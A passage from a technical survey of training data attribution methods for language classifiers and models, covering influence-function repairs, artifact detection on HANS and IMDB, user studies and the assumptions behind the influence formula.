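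Meng and colleagues compute saliency on the probability, which makes the result more puzzling. An edit could lower the saliency of "finest" in the model simply by raising the probability it assigns to the correct label, which would not reduce accuracy. They report accuracy after retraining but not the new saliency scores, so it is unknown whether the models stopped relying on the tokens that the attack targeted.

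No independent replication appears to exist, and the paper doesn't link to any code. The smaller drops on AG News are plausible, but they need a control. I would not draw any conclusion from the figures near zero until somebody reproduces them.

Controls require extra training runs. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that may keep the added computation manageable by editing particular batches of training data, then retraining the model on them from saved checkpoints.

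### Repairing predictions with edited copies

For repair, Meng and colleagues reverse both goals, raising the saliency that supports the correct label or lowering the saliency that supports the wrong one. They start from misclassified examples in a development set, labelled data kept apart from the training and test sets. They add edited copies of the training examples to the training set and keep the originals. Since these edits don't have to be hard to notice, the method can use antonyms as well as synonyms.

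The best result was a gain of about one point in test accuracy, with four edited copies for each misclassified example. With many more copies, the model overfitted the development set, and test accuracy dropped sharply. (The paper is inconsistent about where the decline begins. It describes accuracy as rising up to eight copies but places the best result at four.)

This test is fairer than the attack because accuracy is measured on different examples from those used for the edits. The gain is also larger than it sounds. The original models misclassify only 6.8% of the IMDB reviews and 5.6% of the AG News articles, so one percentage point is roughly a sixth of the errors.

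Even so, the influence scores may contribute little to the improvement. Adding varied copies of training data can by itself improve a classifier, and Meng and colleagues don't compare their copies with randomly edited ones. Replacing words with antonyms can also make a label wrong, because the label stays the same. For example, changing "good" to "bad" in a favourable review can produce a complaint with a positive label.

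### Fine-tuning on influential examples

Guo, Rajani and colleagues (2020) point out in *FastIF* that this kind of repair requires training another model. They instead train the existing model for a few more steps on training examples that influence functions identify as helpful.

The retraining experiments first required faster influence functions. On MultiNLI, a natural language inference dataset with about 390,000 training pairs, finding the most influential examples for one test pair took more than two hours, even with the first nine layers of BERT frozen. FastIF scores only the training pairs whose internal representations are closest to the test pair's. It also uses settings for the inverse-Hessian recursion that need less computation, and spreads the work over several processors. With 1,000 candidate pairs and four graphics cards, the search took about a minute and a half.

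The fast scores had a correlation of more than 0.99 with the full ones, but the search can still miss influential examples. When Guo and colleagues kept the 5,000 nearest pairs, they captured only about 20% of the most influential ones. Keeping 50,000 raised the share to about 60%. With just 1,000 candidates, FastIF probably misses most of the top examples.

A retraining check suggests that the examples the fast method does find are still useful. For each of ten test pairs, Guo and colleagues removed between 1 and 100 influential training pairs and retrained the model. The test loss rose when they removed helpful examples and fell when they removed harmful ones. The changes were similar for the fast and full methods, and generally larger than those from random removal.

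The repair experiment used HANS, a test set that exposes shortcuts in natural language inference. A model that relies on word overlap will predict that "the judge thanked the baker" entails "the baker thanked the judge", because the second sentence contains only words from the first. Models trained on MultiNLI make this mistake almost every time.

Guo and colleagues drew ten labelled pairs, which they call anchor points, from the HANS validation set. They found training examples that were helpful for these anchors, took one training step on ten of those examples, and repeated the process ten times with new anchors. As baselines, they took the same steps on random examples and on the anchors.

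| Test set | Source of the helpful examples | Gain in accuracy | Advantage over training on the anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | MultiNLI, already used in training | 5.8% | 2.5% |
| HANS | HANS training set, new to the model | 5.9% | 2.8% |
| ANLI, a harder inference dataset | ANLI training set, new to the model | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Amazon-WILDS, product reviews | Amazon-WILDS, already used in training | Little or none | Little or none |

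The comparison with training on the anchors matters most, because anyone who has labelled examples of an error could train on them directly. In three of the four cases, using the anchors to search for helpful examples worked better. On the product reviews, neither method made much difference, so Guo and colleagues suspect that the anchors didn't represent the test set well. The gain on HANS was uneven. For the word-overlap pairs, the loss improved but the accuracy did not, because the probabilities moved towards the correct label without changing the prediction.

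Harmful examples had a weaker, opposite effect. Guo and colleagues found a likely reason when they scored training pairs against 100 word-overlap errors. Only 5% of the scores were helpful, but these were about 25 times as strong on average as the harmful ones. Adding weight to a few helpful examples should therefore change predictions more than deleting harmful ones.

They also tested whether influential examples explain the model's behaviour. They trained a second BERT model to imitate the first one's predictions, then gave it one more training step on a single influential example. The second model usually became better at predicting the first model's output on the test pair, and random examples helped less. This is some evidence that influential examples carry information about individual predictions, though the test covered only 20 pairs.

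### Adding a person's judgement

FastIF scores whole training examples, so its scores can't show whether an example is helpful because of the shortcut or for an unrelated reason. *HILDIF* (Zylberajch, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) leaves this decision to a person. It shows the user an anchor point and an influential training example, and the user rates their similarity from 1 to 5. Two examples count as similar if they share a shortcut or verbal artifact.

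The tool then makes ten copies of the training example for each point of the rating, so an example with a rating of 3 yields 30 copies. To vary the wording, it replaces random words with synonyms or translates the text into another language and back. Finally, it fine-tunes the model on the copies.

Zylberajch and colleagues tested this with one expert user and five anchor points. The table shows accuracy on the HANS pairs in which the second sentence does not follow from the first, with 20 influential examples per anchor. Each column covers a different shortcut: the second sentence uses only words from the first, repeats an unbroken stretch of it, or repeats a complete grammatical unit from it.

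| Procedure | Shared words | Unbroken stretch | Grammatical unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.98% | 1.30% | 5.74% |
| Influential examples only, random anchors | 1.12% | 1.29% | 5.99% |
| Copies and ratings, random anchors | 2.06% | 4.20% | 19.21% |
| Copies without ratings, handpicked anchors | 3.76% | 4.01% | 32.34% |
| Copies and ratings, handpicked anchors | 20.76% | 18.80% | 41.58% |

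The user's ratings made a large difference when the anchors clearly showed a shortcut, because the ratings concentrated the copies on examples that shared the relevant feature. A larger number of copies doesn't explain the difference, since the version without ratings treated every example as a 5 and so produced at least as many.

The repaired model still did worse than chance (50%), and it lost some accuracy on the pairs in which the second sentence does follow. For shared words, accuracy on these pairs fell from 99.56% to 92.70%. The experiment has no condition in which the user rates randomly chosen training examples, so it doesn't show how much influence functions contributed.

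The second row of the table uses the FastIF procedure but shows almost none of the improvement that Guo and colleagues reported, probably because the anchors differed. Guo and colleagues drew new anchors from the HANS validation set in each of ten rounds, whereas Zylberajch and colleagues ran a single round with five anchors from MultiNLI and used HANS only for testing. FastIF's repair therefore seems to need labelled examples of the error it is meant to fix.

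HILDIF resembles a hybrid method because the user judges which feature of a training example makes it relevant. TFA might automate part of this judgment by marking the words behind an example's influence, but Zylberajch and colleagues didn't combine the two.

### Training a model to have different influences

Another approach, *Influence Tuning* (Han and Tsvetkov, 2021), changes the influence scores themselves, based on the idea that a feature irrelevant to the task should not affect which training examples influence a prediction.

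They take a training example $q$ and two groups of $k$ other training examples with the same label. The examples $a_i$ share the irrelevant feature with $q$, and the examples $b_i$ do not. The extra loss is the squared difference between the two groups' average influence on $q$:

$$J = \left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} I(a_i, q) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} I(b_i, q)\right)^2$$

Here $I$ is the gradient cosine, so minimising $J$ requires second derivatives. Training alternates between this loss and the ordinary one.

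Embedding tuning, a version that needs less computation, uses only the final-layer weights for the correct label $y$. The gradient for these weights is $(p_y - 1)h$, where $h$ is the final layer's input vector. The factor $p_y - 1$ cancels in the cosine between two texts' gradients, leaving the cosine between their $h$ vectors. Embedding tuning thus trains the model to place texts with the same label equally close together, whether or not they share the irrelevant feature.

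Han and Tsvetkov tried both versions on two artificial tasks. In TextLen, the model classifies sentences as short or long. Each sentence begins with "Negative." or "Positive.", and this word matches the length in 90% of training sentences but only half of test sentences. In MSGS, the label depends on whether the main verb ends in "-ing", but the order of "the" and "a" also predicts the label in 99.7% of training sentences.

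The comparison method, adversarial training, trains the model to predict the label while making it hard for a second classifier to recover the irrelevant feature from the model's representations. The table shows test accuracy averaged over five random seeds.

| Method | TextLen | MSGS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.00% | 75.33% |
| Adversarial training | 78.44% | 83.41% |
| Influence tuning | 80.48% | 88.23% |
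| Embedding tuning | 82.20% | 87.45% |
| Training without the misleading first word | 84.96% | – |

Influence tuning also reduced the average difference in influence between the two groups, as intended. On TextLen, the difference fell from 0.093 to 0.035, compared with 0.019 for a model trained without the misleading words.

Han and Tsvetkov write that their method significantly outperforms adversarial training, but the significance tests they report compare each method with ordinary fine-tuning. With only five seeds, the advantage over adversarial training is less certain. The results on MSGS vary a lot. Influence tuning reached 93.57% with half of the feature labels and 88.23% with all of them.

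The main practical limit is that someone has to know about the artifact in advance and label which examples contain it. Labelling a fifth of the training set was enough to match or slightly beat adversarial training with full labels, although this result is an average that leaves out runs that failed to learn the training set. A hybrid method could help discover the artifact.

### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting in language models

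The experiments so far use classifiers. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (September 2026), Luo, Wang and colleagues instead used language models that write answers, and compared several ways of changing the same influential training examples. They fine-tuned four models with between one and seven billion parameters, each on 64,000 pairs of instructions and responses.

Luo and colleagues studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They had another language model, DeepSeek-Chat, write a short abstaining answer to each of 300 such questions, and replaced the test loss in the influence formula with the average log-probability of these answers. They selected the 1,600 training examples with the highest scores, which should encourage abstention, and the 1,600 with the lowest, which should discourage it. One "helpful" example pairs a request for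 the social security number of Alice from Wonderland with a refusal. One "harmful" example pairs a question about whether two pieces of music are similar with a vague but confident comparison.

Luo and colleagues tested four changes to each group: deleting it, doubling its weight in the loss, replacing its responses with statements of abstention, and replacing them with statements of compliance. They retrained from the same starting model each time and kept the training examples in the same order.

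Deletion and doubling are the changes that influence functions are meant to predict, but they had weak and inconsistent effects. Neither reliably had a larger effect than the same change to random examples, and abstention sometimes moved in the wrong direction. Varying the weight or the number of examples didn't produce a consistent trend.

Rewriting worked much better. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions on which the models abstained after 1,600 training responses were rewritten as abstentions.

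| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | "Helpful" examples rewritten | "Harmful" examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

This is stronger evidence than the attack in *Pair the Dots* because it includes a random control. Every rewritten example received the same kind of response, so the advantage over the random column must come from the choice of examples. On the smallest model, rewriting examples chosen by influence scores also had larger lasting effects than rewriting those chosen by TRAK, simpler gradient scores or a probe for unanswerable questions. The effect grew as the number of rewritten examples increased from 800 to 3,200.

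However, the models' overall accuracy at deciding when to abstain stayed within about 1.5 points of the original in every case. They correctly abstained more often, but they also stopped answering a similar number of questions that did have an answer. The effect was largest for the kinds of unanswerable question that Luo and colleagues had used to compute the influence scores, and much smaller for questions that merely lacked context.

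Luo and colleagues also recalculated the influence of the selected examples with the new responses, keeping the original model fixed. The scores rose for both groups, and those of the "harmful" examples changed from negative to positive. The formula for an edited training example measures the difference between the original and new scores, so it predicted the right direction even for a complete rewrite. Meng and colleagues use this difference to choose their edits, whereas Luo and colleagues choose examples by their original scores and apply the same kind of rewrite to all of them.

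The pattern was similar when Luo and colleagues studied refusals of dangerous requests in OLMo2-7B. Rewriting the "helpful" examples as refusals raised the safety score on one set of harmful prompts from 79.2% to 88.0%, while rewriting random examples gave 79.5%. Deleting or upweighting examples gave scores between 76.3% and 79.3%. But rewriting the "helpful" examples also made the model refuse many more harmless requests, and its score on a test for this problem fell from 51.6% to 25.2% (higher is better).

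Lee, Rosser and colleagues (2026) also got weak results from deletion in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They ranked 25,000 fine-tuning documents by influence on broad behaviours, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained a small set of added weights. The results did not clearly differ from those of random removal and were often worse.

Removal has worked in other settings. Chen and colleagues delayed the formation of induction heads by leaving out at most a tenth of the training data. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) reports a 1.5% gain in accuracy after filtering harmful examples from a human preference dataset. Results may differ because of redundancy. If thousands of documents teach a broad behaviour such as abstention, the remaining ones can make up for those removed, while a narrower mechanism may depend on fewer examples. Rewriting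 avoids this problem because it adds a new signal as well as removing the old one.

Editing influential examples doesn't always work either. In *Infusion*, Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026) reliably changed behaviour only in image models, and the effects on language models faded with longer training.

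## Tests with known artifacts and with users

Retraining experiments check whether influence scores predict the effect of changing the training data. But a person debugging a model needs an explanation that leads to the cause of an error. To test whether explanations do this, researchers use artifacts, which are correlations between a feature and a label that hold in the training data but not in the task. If researchers know that a model relies on an artifact, they know that a good explanation of its predictions should include that artifact.

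This ground truth is partial because it covers one feature and doesn't show what else the model uses. Pezeshkpour and colleagues also point out that a model may not exploit an artifact in its training data, or may exploit it in general but not for a particular prediction. Researchers therefore need to check that the model relies on the artifact before using it to judge an explanation. They usually do this by changing the feature in the test input and seeing whether the prediction changes.

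### A test set built around shortcuts

Much of this work uses HANS, the test set on which Guo and colleagues tried their repairs. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built HANS around three shortcuts, after counting how often each gives the right answer in the MultiNLI training set. In the table, each row's counts include those of the rows below it.

| Shortcut: the second sentence follows if it... | Example where the shortcut fails | Supporting pairs in MultiNLI | Contradicting pairs |
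|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only words from the first | "The doctor was paid by the actor" → "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 | 261 |
| Repeats an unbroken stretch of the first | "The doctor near the actor danced" → "The actor danced" | 1,274 | 72 |
| Repeats a complete grammatical unit of the first | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" → "The artist slept" | 1,004 | 58 |

Even the 261 exceptions may not stop a model from learning the word-overlap shortcut. In 133 of them, the first sentence contains a negation that the second lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle these by learning a separate rule about negation.

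HANS consists of 30,000 pairs generated from templates, half following the shortcuts and half breaking them. BERT and three older models nearly always predicted that the second sentence followed. BERT misclassified every pair in which the subject and object swap places. The pairs are somewhat hard for people too, and 95 crowd workers averaged 76% accuracy. But the workers made mistakes about equally often on both kinds of pair, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the models' lopsided errors.

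The most useful result for training data attribution is that McCoy and colleagues largely removed the problem by changing the training data. They added 30,000 pairs of the same types to MultiNLI, about 8% of its size, and the retrained BERT did very well on HANS. In a variant of this experiment, they left out the pairs in which a passive first sentence entails the second, but kept many in which it doesn't. BERT then got every pair of the omitted type wrong, probably because it had learned that a passive first sentence never entails the second.

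The training data is only part of the cause, however. A model that processes sentences as grammatical trees handled two of the shortcuts better than two other models trained on the same pairs. A list of influential examples can't show this effect of the model's design.

### Measuring word overlap through influence

Han and colleagues used HANS to test whether influence functions could reveal an artifact behind a single prediction. They first checked that the influence scores were meaningful for BERT. For each test input, they removed a tenth of the 10,000 training examples, retrained the model, and measured the change in its confidence in the original prediction. They averaged the results over five random seeds.

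| Training examples removed | Sentiment | Natural language inference |
|---|---|---|
| Most supportive of the prediction | −6.00% | −11.62% |
| Most opposed to the prediction | +0.17% | +2.01% |
| Influence closest to zero | −1.30% | +1.01% |
| Random | −1.67% | +0.13% |

Removing the supportive examples clearly had the largest effect. The scores were less informative about opposing examples, since removing them changed the confidence only slightly.

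The next test compared influence functions with saliency scores. For each test input, it used the training examples that had the predicted label and contained the most supportive token. In sentiment analysis, these examples tended to have a higher influence than examples containing a token of median or negative saliency. In natural language inference, the order was reversed. This agrees with the token-deletion test.

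In one HANS example, the model correctly predicted that "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" entails "The secretary encouraged the manager". The entailment does not depend on any single word. The training pairs that most supported the prediction were not about managers or secretaries, but the two sentences in each pair shared many words. One pair repeated "Because you're having fun". Another matched "Inverse price caps" with "Inward caps on price", which has a different meaning.

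To turn this observation into a number, Han and colleagues calculated the share of words in each training pair's second sentence that also appear in its first. They then fitted a quadratic curve to this overlap $o_i$ as a function of the pair's influence $I_i$, measured in standard deviations from the mean:

$$o_i \approx a + b\,I_i + c\,I_i^2$$

A positive $c$ means that overlap is higher among the most influential pairs, both supportive and opposing. A straight line can't rise at both ends, so a curve is needed to capture this pattern. If overlap runs from 0 to 1, a $c$ of 0.0033 adds about 3 percentage points at three standard deviations and 33 points at ten.

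They computed $c$ for 30 HANS pairs and 50 ordinary MultiNLI pairs. They also negated the second sentence in the HANS pairs where it follows from the first. For these negated pairs, they fitted the same curve to the presence of a negation in the training pairs.

| Test pairs | $c$ for word overlap (× 1,000) | $c$ for negation (× 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| HANS, model predicts that the second sentence follows | 3.28 | – |
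| HANS, model predicts that it does not follow | 3.30 | – |
| Ordinary MultiNLI pairs | 0.65 | – |
| HANS pairs labelled as entailment | 3.05 | −1.13 |
| The same pairs with the second sentence negated | 0.53 | 0.27 |

Han and colleagues conclude that the model detects word overlap in HANS sentence pairs even when it predicts that the second sentence does not follow from the first. They also conclude that it relies less on overlap in ordinary pairs, and that it weighs overlap against negation when a pair contains both.

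A simpler explanation may be that the coefficient reflects how much the test pair's own two sentences overlap, because influence functions tend to return training pairs that resemble the test pair. Every unedited HANS pair has complete overlap, which would explain why the coefficient is the same for both predictions. Ordinary pairs have less overlap, and negation also reduces it. When "The lawyers saw the professor" becomes "The lawyers did not see the professor", only four of its seven words appear in the pair's first sentence, which lacks "did", "not" and "see".

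Testing the retrained BERT model from *Right for the Wrong Reasons* would show whether the measure tracks reliance on overlap or only resemblance, since that model no longer relies on overlap for most HANS pairs. If its coefficient on those pairs stayed high, the measure would be tracking resemblance. Han and colleagues warn that finding an artifact in the influential examples is necessary but not sufficient to conclude that the model used it.

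Their measure also requires someone to propose word overlap first. The formula can confirm a suspicion about an artifact but can't suggest one.

### Recovering film ratings and word overlap

Pezeshkpour and colleagues designed TFA to suggest possible artifacts. They first tested it on two artifacts that other researchers had already reported, so they knew what it should find.

The first artifact is the numerical rating, such as "8/10", that some IMDB reviewers include in their text. A rating is good evidence of the reviewer's opinion, so it counts as an artifact only if the model is supposed to judge sentiment from the rest of the review. To check that their BERT model relied on ratings, the researchers changed the ratings in 100 test reviews. Removing the rating flipped 9% of the predictions. Subtracting it from 10 flipped 34%, and replacing it with 1 in positive reviews and 10 in negative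 ones flipped 38%.

They then counted how often the five highest-ranked tokens for a test review included a number from 1 to 10. Feature attribution ranked the tokens of the test review itself, while the TFA variants ranked tokens from the training reviews.

The other artifact was word overlap. The researchers trained a model on 10,000 MultiNLI pairs and took 1,000 HANS pairs, focusing on those the model wrongly labelled as entailment. Saliency scores help little here because every word in the second sentence also appears in the first, so any highlighted word would seem to confirm the artifact. Training pairs do contain words that appear in only one sentence, so the researchers counted how often the top token in a retrieved training pair appeared in both sentences.

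In the table, "word classifier" is the logistic regression variant of TFA.

| Method | A rating among the top five tokens (IMDB) | Top token in both sentences (HANS) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.7% | 16.7% |
| Gradient | 64.0% | – |
| Integrated gradients | 78.0% | – |
| RelatIF alone | 0.0% | 32.0% |
| Euclidean similarity + gradient | 84.0% | 71.6% |
| Euclidean similarity + integrated gradients | 53.0% | 80.9% |
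| Euclidean similarity + word classifier | 99.0% | – |
| RelatIF + gradient | 98.0% | 37.9% |
| RelatIF + integrated gradients | 78.0% | 39.5% |
| RelatIF + word classifier | 48.0% | – |

No hybrid variant is best on every test. The one that does best on HANS finds the ratings in only 53% of the reviews, which is worse than either kind of saliency score alone. RelatIF with the word classifier does even worse, and RelatIF with integrated gradients does no better than integrated gradients alone. Two other variants find the ratings in 98% and 99% of the reviews, clearly more than saliency scores do. With only 100 reviews, the difference between 84% and 78% could easily be due to chance.

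The 99% result is also an odd success for a hybrid method, because the variant that achieved it only finds training reviews with similar internal representations and looks for the words that set them apart. It uses neither influence estimates nor feature attribution, the two methods that TFA was meant to combine.

RelatIF's zero on the ratings is weaker evidence against it than it appears, because RelatIF scores whole reviews and doesn't rank words. A person would have to notice the ratings by reading the reviews. Its 32.0% on HANS presumably comes from picking words at random from the pairs it retrieves. If so, most of the gain seems to come from retrieving pairs with a high overlap, since 32.0% is already about twice the random rate and adding gradients raises it by only another 6 points.

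The same question applies to the high HANS scores for Euclidean similarity. A HANS pair's nearest neighbours are likely to have high word overlap too, and when a pair's sentences share nearly all their words, any highlighted word counts as a success. A control that highlights a random word in each pair retrieved by Euclidean similarity is missing. In their 2021 comparison, Pezeshkpour and colleagues had already found that similarity-based methods detected this artifact well without highlighting any words.

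A high detection rate also doesn't mean that a method's explanations are faithful. Inverting the rating changed at most 38% of the predictions, so in many reviews the other words were enough to determine the label. The rating could still have affected the model's confidence in those reviews, but it was not necessarily one of the five most important words. A method that includes a rating in nearly every list of important words is useful for finding unknown artifacts, but it may mislead someone who wants to know why the model classified a particular review as it did.

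Detection rates don't measure false alarms, because they cover only models that rely on the artifact. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) measured false alarms for image classifiers in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained some models on images in which a text tag marked one class, and others on clean images. They then scored how similar the saliency maps were to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, with a score of 1 for identical maps.

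For photographs of dogs, the integrated-gradients maps had an average similarity of 0.79 for the model that relied on the tag and 0.77 for the one that didn't. For X-rays of hands, the gap was wider, at 0.67 and 0.46. A person looking at the dog maps would suspect both models of relying on the tag. Nobody has run the equivalent test for TFA on text, which would use TFA to explain a model trained on reviews without ratings.

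### Statistics that need no model

A simpler way to look for artifacts is to count words and labels in the training data. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often a word $w$ and a label $y$ occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w, y) = \log \frac{p(w, y)}{p(w)\,p(y)}$$

Suppose half of the reviews are positive. A word that occurs in three reviews, all positive, has a PMI of $\log 2 = 0.69$ with the positive label. A word that occurs in 400 reviews, 280 of them positive, has a PMI of only $\log 1.4 = 0.34$, although the evidence for its correlation with the label is much stronger. The competency score accounts for the amount of evidence by measuring how many standard errors a word's label frequencies lie from an even split, which is 1.7 for the rare word and 8 for the common one.

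On the IMDB data, one of the five words with the highest PMI was a rating (a number from 1 to 10). None of the five words with the highest competency scores was a rating, although ratings did appear in the top ten. Pezeshkpour and colleagues report these as 20% and 0% in their results table. These percentages aren't comparable to the others in the table, because they describe one list for the whole training set instead of 100 lists for 100 reviews. The researchers note that the comparison favours TFA, because TFA starts from test reviews that all contain a rating.

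Someone reading a list of ten words ranked by competency score would have found the ratings without a trained model, gradients or a special test set. For single-word artifacts, this ranking is a strong competitor to hybrid methods.

Word counts can't show whether a trained model uses the correlation, or whether the correlation caused a particular mistake. Counts of single words also miss patterns such as the overlap between two sentences. Researchers could count overlap too, but they would have to think of it first.

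### Artifacts in tweets and yes/no questions

Pezeshkpour and colleagues also used their methods to look for artifacts that nobody had reported. They searched a dataset of 25,000 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or non-toxic. They knew from earlier research that toxicity classifiers rate tweets in African American English as more toxic. They examined tweets that their BERT model had misclassified, ignoring words from a lexicon of hate speech because those are legitimate signs of toxicity.

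The researchers read the influential training tweets and noticed nothing unusual. Saliency scores and TFA each produced a list of six tokens that seemed to have little to do with toxicity. To check the lists, the researchers replaced each token with BERT's mask token, a placeholder for a hidden word, and counted how many predictions changed.

| Masked token | Listed by | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
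| white | TFA | 33.3% |
| you | Both | 13.6% |
| the | Saliency | 12.7% |
| is | TFA | 12.5% |
| full stop | Saliency | 12.1% |
| colon | Saliency | 11.1% |
| @ | Both | 10.5% |
| ! | TFA | 7.6% |
| & | Saliency | 7.1% |
| trash | TFA | 5.0% |
| Random token | – | 1.8% |

All ten tokens matter more than a random one, so the model relies on punctuation and function words to some extent. The margin may be somewhat inflated because full stops and "@" often occur several times in a tweet, and masking every occurrence removes more text than masking one random token.

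TFA has little advantage over saliency in the table. The average change is 13.8% for TFA's six tokens and 11.2% for saliency's, but TFA's average falls to 9.8% without "white". "White" and "trash" may not be artifacts, because together they form an insult. PMI and competency scores also ranked "is", "the", "trash" and the full stop highly. The bias against African American English prompted the search, but the masking test doesn't show that these tokens cause it.

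The other new finding comes from BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages. The researchers read the training examples that RelatIF ranked highest for misclassified questions and noticed that the training and test questions often had the same form. For "Is veterinary science the same as veterinary medicine?", the top training question was "Is thai basil the same as sweet basil?" They then applied the word classifier to test questions containing "same". In half of these cases, "same" was among the ten words most strongly associated with influence.

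To test whether the model depended on this form, they rewrote every test question of the type "Is X the same as Y?" in two ways. Rewriting it as "Is X and Y the same?" keeps the meaning, but 10% of the answers changed. Rewriting it as "Is X different from Y?" reverses the meaning, so every answer should have changed, but only 23% did.

The model clearly failed to understand many of these questions, but it is less clear that their form caused the failure. A model that used only the passage would also give the same answer when "the same as" became "different from". If the exact wording had mattered a lot, the harmless rewording should have changed more than a tenth of the answers.

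Pezeshkpour and colleagues acknowledge that this pattern doesn't quite meet their definition of an artifact, since the form of the question doesn't favour either answer. They also found it by reading influential examples, so the discovery was mostly due to training data attribution rather than the hybrid method.

### Nine people looking for planted words

Evaluating a method by its detection rate assumes that a person will recognise the artifact once it appears on a list. Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested this assumption with nine graduate students in language processing and machine learning, all experienced with similar models.

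The experiments used IMDB reviews with three planted artifacts. The first was one of six neutral adjectives, such as "regular" or "mysterious", inserted into positive reviews. The second was one of six common first names, which replaced the names in positive reviews. For the third, male pronouns were left only in positive reviews and female pronouns only in negative ones. In the test set, the adjectives and pronouns appeared in both kinds of review, so a model that relied on them would make mistakes.

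Each student completed three tasks, each with a different artifact and a different kind of explanation. In each task, they saw explanations of ten misclassified reviews and named the words they suspected and the label each word favoured. They could also type in their own text and see the model's prediction.

| Explanation | Planted words identified | Correct label for the word | Queries to the model | Minutes |
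|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelatIF | 3.7% | 100.0% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.6% | 100.0% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| RelatIF + gradient | 47.0% | 94.5% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

Whole training reviews were almost useless, and most students who saw only those gave up early. A film review can be several paragraphs long, and a reader given only a list of reviews has no cue to look at the word "regular". Marking the influential words helped a great deal.

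The comparison with saliency is much less certain. If each figure is an average of nine scores, the hybrid's lead of 15.4 points amounts to about 1.4 perfect scores, so one or two students could account for it. The researchers assigned artifacts to methods at random, and with so few people, one method could easily have ended up with more of the easy artifacts. They report no significance test.

Students with the hybrid explanation also took nearly two minutes longer than those with saliency and queried the model more often. Pezeshkpour and colleagues suggest that influential training words are harder to interpret without experimenting. Some of the extra accuracy may therefore come from the queries. A group with access to the model but no explanation would have shown how accurate students could be through trial and error alone.

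The task was also easier than a real search for artifacts. The researchers told the students that an artifact was a link between particular words and the sentiment label, so the students knew to look for single words. Each planted word almost always appeared with the same label, whereas real artifacts are usually weaker. The planted words also occurred in the test reviews, where saliency scores could reveal them too, so the study didn't test TFA's main theoretical advantage, its ability to reveal a pattern missing from the test input.

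### When nobody knows what to look for

The known-artifact tests all use inputs chosen to contain the artifact. Every IMDB test review contained a rating, and every HANS pair had complete word overlap. In practice, someone who could assemble such a set would already suspect the artifact. Pezeshkpour and colleagues acknowledge that their approach depends on the validation set in this way.

Their searches of tweets and BoolQ questions partly answer this concern, because they began with ordinary test examples that the model got wrong. But this approach works only if the artifact causes errors in the ordinary test set. When the same procedure produced the training and test data, a shortcut usually gives the right answer in both. BERT scored well on MultiNLI while failing on HANS, so examining its MultiNLI errors would have been a poor way to find the word-overlap shortcut.

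The study by Adebayo and colleagues suggests how much prior knowledge matters to people. They asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. Some classifiers relied on a planted signal, and they warned some participants about such signals. Participants saw SmoothGrad saliency maps, influential training images, TCAV scores (which measure a model's sensitivity to a user-defined concept), or only the predictions. The table gives the median answers, from 1 for "definitely not" to 5 for "definitely".

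| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only the TCAV group clearly rejected the flawed model, and only when warned. Participants who saw influential images gave sound and flawed models the same median rating, whether or not they had been warned, so the images made them more cautious but didn't help them tell the models apart.

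Adebayo and colleagues did not test a hybrid method, and highlighting the tag in a training image might have worked better than showing the image alone. But they advise users of influence functions to choose a test input that contains the suspected signal, which is also the condition for TFA. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. It proposes a measure that applies to every type of explanation method, and argues that some of them may detect artifacts the user doesn't know about.

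Pezeshkpour and colleagues suggest that annotators could build a challenging validation set interactively, by writing difficult inputs and watching where the model fails. Annotators would not need a theory of the artifact in advance, only enough failures to apply the attribution methods to. The paper leaves this to future work, so it is still unknown whether trial and error would produce a set as revealing as HANS, which McCoy and colleagues built from specific hypotheses about syntax.

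## Controlled tests of influence estimates and saliency scores

Meng and colleagues' method relies on two numbers, a saliency score and an influence estimate, and researchers have checked the accuracy of each against more direct measurements. Tests with known artifacts don't measure this accuracy, because they show only whether an explanation contains a word that researchers planted or already suspected.

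### Three assumptions that deep networks break

Deep networks usually break three assumptions behind the influence formula: that the training loss has a unique minimum, that training has reached it, and that the Hessian has an inverse there.

If the model in the earlier example with ten data points predicts $\theta_1 + \theta_2$ instead of a single $\theta$, it has one parameter too many. Any two values that add up to 5 now fit the data equally well, so the minimum is no longer unique. Every entry of the Hessian is 1, so it has no inverse. Gradient descent changes both parameters by the same amount, so where it ends depends on where it starts. From $(1, 0)$, it goes to $(3, 2)$.

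Suppose the prediction for a test input depends on $\theta_1$ alone. If we remove the data point 14 and continue training from $(3, 2)$, the parameters move to $(2.5, 1.5)$ and the test prediction falls by 0.5. The influence function, with slight damping so that an inverse exists, estimates a fall of 0.45. But if we retrain from scratch and happen to start at $(0, 1)$, the parameters end at $(1.5, 2.5)$ and the prediction falls by 1.5, two thirds of which comes from the new starting point.

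Unfinished training causes a similar problem. If training stopped early, continuing it without one example changes the predictions partly because the model trains for longer.

Damping doesn't always make the Hessian positive definite. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, found a Hessian eigenvalue of about −5 in an image classifier whose regularisation constant was about $10^{-4}$. Damping would have to be about 50,000 times that constant to remove the negative curvature.

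### The fragility result and the reply to it

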